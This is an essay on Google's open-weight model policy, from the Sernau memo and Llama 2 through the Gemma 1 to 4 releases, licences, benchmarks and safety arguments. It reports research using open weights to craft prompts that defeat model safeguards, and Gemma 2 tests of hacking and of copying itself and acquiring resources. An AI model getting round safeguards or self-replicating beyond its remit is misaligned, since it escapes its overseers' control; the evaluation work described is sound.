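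Sernau was right about people leaving. Besides Shazeer, Google has lost John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind and has gone to Anthropic, Axios reports. Such researchers can take ideas with them, but a new employer still needs chips and data to use those ideas, whereas publishing the weights would give competitors the finished model.

Sernau's argument about misuse concerns marginal risk, so it holds only for models no better than those already freely available. It supports releasing small models in 2023, which is all he asked for, much better than it supports releasing Gemini Ultra.

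He also didn't mention that Google already had small public models. Businesses were free to use Flan-T5, yet the people he admired were building on leaked weights that they couldn't legally use commercially. To benefit as Meta did, Google would have needed to release a model that developers liked as much as Llama.

### Llama 2 and Google's response

In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, which had up to 70 billion parameters, and this time it allowed commercial use. The licence was not open source, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model. The first condition affected hardly any companies except Meta's largest competitors, including Google.

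Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that releasing the model would let more developers build on it and more people find and fix its safety problems. He had given investors a more commercial reason in April, saying that because Meta did not sell cloud computing, it would benefit if the whole industry settled on its tools and improved them. Sernau had made a similar argument about owning the platform.

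Google's incentives differed from Meta's because it sold access to its own models, and free weights could take customers away from them. But it also rented out computers that people used to run free models. In August 2023 it added Llama 2 to Vertex AI, so it could earn money from Meta's release without releasing weights of its own.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored ten developers in October 2023, giving Meta's Llama 2 100% for access to the model and Google's PaLM 2 33%. Withholding the weights doesn't fully explain PaLM 2's low score, since GPT-4 was also closed and got 67%. Llama 2 also scored higher for openness about the computing behind the model (57% against 14%) and about data (40% against 20%). PaLM 2 scored higher for documenting what the model could do (80% against 60%).

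Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to Sernau's memo in an interview with The Verge that July. He believed the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, and he expected the competitiveness of Google's researchers to help put the company in front. His response addressed the prediction that Google would lose but left open whether it should release small models. Google did so seven months later with Gemma, though the timing doesn't show that the memo persuaded anyone.

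### DeepMind's papers since 2023

The tighter policy on papers seems to have lasted and become stricter. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had added more vetting and bureaucracy to protect its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that management sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely, including some with sensitive information about Gemini. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. All three articles draw on the Financial Times report, so they don't confirm each other.

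Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. Publishing such work could embarrass Google but would not help anyone build a better chatbot, so withholding it would have had little to do with guarding technical secrets. DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as an attempt to get ahead.

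DeepMind kept publishing. According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog, it replied that it still put out hundreds of papers a year and that researchers learned early in the new process what they could publish. Google DeepMind's list includes *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, a paper on language models from January 2025. But the critics were worried about which papers were missing, and the number published doesn't show that.

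Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be unlikely to release something as important as AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. She may be right, but the reported embargoes targeted generative AI, where Google's main competitors are, and AlphaFold is a tool for biologists.

Google was also slow to publish safety information. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview in 2025 and published a six-page summary of the model and its testing three weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers called the delay a breach of trust and complained that the summary lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker excuse for withholding details of safety tests than for withholding Gemini's training methods, because competitors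 would learn little from a fuller account of the tests.

In December 2025, Dean still described research as open, telling Hemmadi (2025), in *AI sovereignty and talent wars won't slow Google down, chief scientist says*, that "the whole academic landscape is really without borders". He was talking about collaboration between researchers in different countries, not about DeepMind's rules. He has since left Google.

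In November 2026, DeepMind employees were objecting to a different restriction, contracts that limit what they can say in public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration at the London lab. Some of the clauses restrict criticism of the company for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not enforce these clauses against former employees and has already changed new employees' contracts, but researchers want the old contracts changed too.

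## Gemma: open weights from February 2024

Google released the first two Gemma models on 21 February 2024, less than three months after it announced Gemini. They had about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters and handled only text, mostly in English. Google published the pretrained weights of each model and a version fine-tuned for conversation. In the technical report, *Gemma* (2024), Google said it had built the models with the research and technology behind Gemini, and named BERT and T5 as precedents.

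Google disclosed more about these small models than about Gemini. It trained the larger one on 6 trillion tokens, using 4,096 of its own chips. That is more text than CNBC reported for PaLM 2, but Gemma was so small that training it took only about 3 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb, or 4% of PaLM 2's total. Google did not release Gemma's training data, although it had released T5's.

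### Google's two reasons

Google gave a commercial reason for releasing Gemma, which it had not done when it released BERT and T5. Tris Warkentin, a director of product management at Google DeepMind, said that developers often mixed open and closed models in one application (Kahn, 2024, *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*). They paid for a closed model only when they needed an extra capability, such as describing what is happening in an image. Running both kinds on one cloud, next to the application's data, avoids the delays and errors of passing data between clouds. Google hoped that offering both would persuade more developers to build everything on its cloud.

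This partly answers the worry that free weights would take customers away from Gemini, since these developers were already using free models for easy work. It is less clear why Google needed to make its own free model, since it already offered Llama 2 on its cloud, which could keep these customers there.

Google's safety argument, in the *Gemma* report, went roughly like this:

1. Openness has benefits. Researchers can study the weights, and small companies can build things they couldn't otherwise afford.
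2. Google can't stop people from fine-tuning Gemma to do harm. Its terms forbid this, but it admitted that they don't prevent it.
3. Google can't filter what a downloaded model writes, as it can with an API. It can only filter the training data, test the model before release and give developers safety tools.
4. The release is irreversible, and nobody has yet properly defined the harms of open models or agreed on how to test for them.
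5. However, people already have access to larger, more capable systems. Google therefore expected Gemma to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", and was confident that the benefits were greater than the risks.

Most of this reasoning supports caution. Only the last step, about marginal risk, explains why Google thought it could release the weights anyway.

### Was the added risk negligible?

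Scores on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, support Google's claim about the first Gemma. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.3%, against 54.8% for the 13-billion version of Llama 2. But Mistral 7B, from a French start-up, had already reached 62.5%. The largest Llama 2 had scored about 69%, so anyone looking for a knowledgeable model to misuse could already download one slightly better than Gemma.

Gemini Ultra, whose weights Google did not release, scored about 90% on MMLU. Gemma got more than three and a half times as many questions wrong, though Ultra's more elaborate prompting accounts for some of the difference. This suggests that Gemma was far weaker than Google's best model, although MMLU tests knowledge rather than the ability to do harm.

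The argument depends heavily on what other companies do. Google could call Gemma's effect negligible because Meta and Mistral had released weights first, and those companies could later point to Gemma to justify their own next models. A long series of releases could make dangerous abilities freely available without any single release looking important. Like Sernau's version, the argument can't justify releasing a model better than those already available.

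Google counted benefits more generously than risks. If one more small model adds little risk because similar models already exist, it should add little benefit for the same reason. Google did later cite a contribution specific to Gemma, saying in *Gemma 2* (2024) that the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces, had helped developers make Navarasa, a version of Gemma for 15 Indian languages.

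Gemma may also have brought a risk that other open models did not. Kahn described work at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers used an open model's weights to design prompts that defeated its safeguards and those of most closed models. Such attacks might work especially well on Gemini, because Gemma shares some of Gemini's technology. Llama's earlier availability does not reduce this risk, which Google left out of the report's discussion of risks.

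### An "open model", but not open source

Google avoided calling Gemma open source. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) explained that the definition of open source sets requirements for redistribution and forbids discrimination. Gemma's terms let individuals, researchers and businesses use the weights for free, pass them on and publish altered versions, but developers had to agree to avoid harmful uses. Jeanine Banks, Google's head of developer relations, told Fortune that these limits were one reason for the name "open model".

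Gemma's terms were looser for businesses than Llama 2's, with no special limits on large competitors. Google wrote in the *Gemma* report that Llama 2's "restrictive licensing" had prevented it from testing that model, so it had to use Meta's published scores.

The ban on harmful uses was a fairly weak part of Google's safety case because criminals can ignore it, and testing mattered more. Google said it had held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models when judging the risk of abuse, because open models have fewer safeguards. It also said it would keep exploring staged releases and access through an API.

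### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Google released Gemma 2 in the summer of 2024 and Gemma 3 in March 2025. The largest version of each had 27 billion parameters, and most versions of Gemma 3 could interpret images. Google trained every Gemma 3 model by distillation from a larger one. By then it was willing to publish small imitations of its bigger models, though it may have withheld Gemini Nano to avoid doing that.

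*Gemma 2* reports the fullest published tests of a Gemma model for dangerous abilities. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 34 of 76 hacking exercises, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and 1 of 13 in a harder set. Google also gave it ten tasks related to copying itself to other machines and acquiring resources. It completed 22 of the 45 intermediate steps but none of the tasks, and failed even to install a Bitcoin wallet. It did better at building rapport, and 80% of the people who chatted with it in one study felt a personal connection.

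These results support the decision to release Gemma 2, but they also show how quickly the open models were improving. Within a year of announcing Ultra, Google released the weights of a model that outperformed it on the easier hacking exercises, although Gemma 2 scored only 75.2% on MMLU.

Google repeated the claim of a "negligible effect" for both generations. It also said it had received no reports of malicious use, but a lack of reports is weak evidence, as it was for GPT-2.

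Google ran a "streamlined" set of tests on Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) argues that thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about a less capable one. That is sensible for abilities, since a weaker model probably can't do what a stronger one can't, but it works less well for safeguards. For example, *Gemini* reports that most outside testing of Gemini Ultra was on versions with safety filters switched on, and a downloaded model doesn't come with those filters.

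The reasoning also becomes less reassuring as the stronger model improves. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google judged that its new model had not reached the critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but found that the model's detailed technical answers could lower some barriers for people with few resources. A result like that would not be enough to show that an open model of nearly the same ability was safe to release.

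### Google withdraws Gemma from AI Studio

By 4 November 2025, Google had switched Gemma off in AI Studio, its website for developers, after a US senator complained that the model had accused her of invented crimes. The Ukrainian news site Pershyi Novynnyi reported this in *Google відключила Gemma в AI Studio після скандалу* (Литвин, 2025).

Google could remove Gemma from AI Studio, where it ran the model, but it couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. Those copies could still produce similar false accusations. Google had foreseen the problem in 2024, when it listed made-up statements among Gemma's risks and noted that filters can reduce them when a model is offered through an API.

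Marginal risk is a weak defence in a case like this. Gemma may have added very little to the total number of invented facts, since other models such as Llama produce them too, but that does not address the senator's complaint, which was about what Google's model had generated about her.

### Gemma 4 drops the use restrictions

On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the open-source licence it had used for BERT and T5. The announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), gave autonomy, control and clarity as the reasons. Developers could change the models however they liked, run them on their own machines, and rely on familiar terms without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", such as those Google had set for earlier Gemma models.

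Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, for a safety tool built on Gemma 3, describes Gemma models as subject to the company's prohibited use policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page mentions no such policy. It lists technical limitations, education and ways to report misuse as the means of limiting malicious use. The Gemma 4 announcement did not explain why Google no longer needed the restrictions.

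Dropping the use restrictions may have made little practical difference, since Google had admitted from the start that they couldn't stop bad actors. They did give Google grounds to object if, say, a company openly sold a version of Gemma for a forbidden purpose. Under Apache 2.0, Google would need a different legal basis to object.

Competition may have influenced the move to Apache 2.0, though Google didn't say so. WaveSpeed's *What Is Google Gemma 4?*, a blog post from an AI company, notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 also used that license. A developer choosing between two similar models has a good reason to pick the one with simpler license terms.

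Gemma's downloads have grown much faster since the licence changed. Google reported over 400 million by April 2026, just over two years after the first release, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced one billion on 20 August. The average rose from about 16 million a month to about 130 million. The new licence arrived with a much better model, so it is unclear from these figures which mattered more. A billion downloads also doesn't mean a billion users, because one person or automated system can download Gemma many times.

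### How close Gemma is to Gemini

Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, gives a rough measure of the gap. It turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated *d* points below another should win about 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of their contests. The ratings below come from Google's technical reports on the three later generations. Ratings from different years can't be compared, but the gaps between models roughly can.

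| Generation and year of ratings | Best Gemma | Best Gemini | Gemma's expected share of wins | Open-weight models rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2024 | 1218 | 1266 | 43% | 4 |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | 1338 | 1384 | 43% | 1 |
| Gemma 4, 2026 | 1451 | 1508 or lower | 42% or more | 6 |

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no rating for any Gemini model. The top model on Arena at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was rated 1508, so no Gemini model could have been rated higher.

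Votes on chatbot answers understate the gap in factual knowledge between Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Gemma 3 nearly matched Gemini 2.0 Pro on a set of maths problems (89.0% against 91.8%), but scored 10.0% against 44.3% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. This is expected, because a small model has less room to store facts.

Gemma 4 outscored Google's best models of early 2025 on some hard tests. Its largest version, with 31 billion parameters, scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro had scored 64.7% and Gemma 3 had scored 42.4%. Part of the improvement probably comes from a new mode in which Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers.

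Google tested Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because the model had become better at science and maths, and found little. Gemma 4 doubled Gemma 3's score on the science questions, but the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* contains no results on weapons or hacking. Google wrote that Gemma 4 went through the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini, whereas in 2024 it had claimed a higher standard for Gemma than for its closed models. It may therefore have run weapons and hacking tests on Gemma 4 without publishing the results.

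The claim of a "negligible effect" is also missing from the Gemma 4 report, and Google didn't explain why. The claim was hardest to defend for Gemma 3. Google had cited "larger and more powerful" open models for Gemma 2 but "larger powerful" ones for Gemma 3, and only one of those, DeepSeek-R1, had a higher rating than Gemma 3. By June 2026 six open-weight models were ahead of Gemma 4, which makes the claim easier to defend again, although some of them may have come out after Gemma 4.

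But all six were far larger than Gemma 4. A compressed copy of Gemma 4's largest version takes up about 19 gigabytes and fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. GLM 5.1, the highest-rated of the six, has 744 billion parameters and would need roughly 460 gigabytes at the same compression. Someone with a single card can't run GLM 5.1, so Gemma 4 could expand what that person can do by more than the ratings suggest, unless another small model is about as good.

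### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta was still Google's main open-weight rival in 2024. It followed Llama 2 with Llama 3 and then Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Of the four open-weight models rated above Gemma 2, two were versions of Llama 3.1 and a third, Athene-70B, was another company's adaptation of Llama 3. The fourth came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

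By March 2025 Gemma 3 was rated 1338 on Arena, compared with 1269 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has fifteen times as many parameters. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was rated 1257. Meta has since released Llama 4, again under its own community licence rather than an open-source one, according to WaveSpeed.

Google's June 2026 table of leading open-weight models includes none from Meta. Apart from Gemma, every open-weight model in it is Chinese: GLM from Z.ai, MiMo from Xiaomi, Kimi from Moonshot, Qwen from Alibaba, and DeepSeek's models. To argue again that a new Gemma adds little risk because stronger open models exist, Google would now have to rely on what Chinese companies choose to release.
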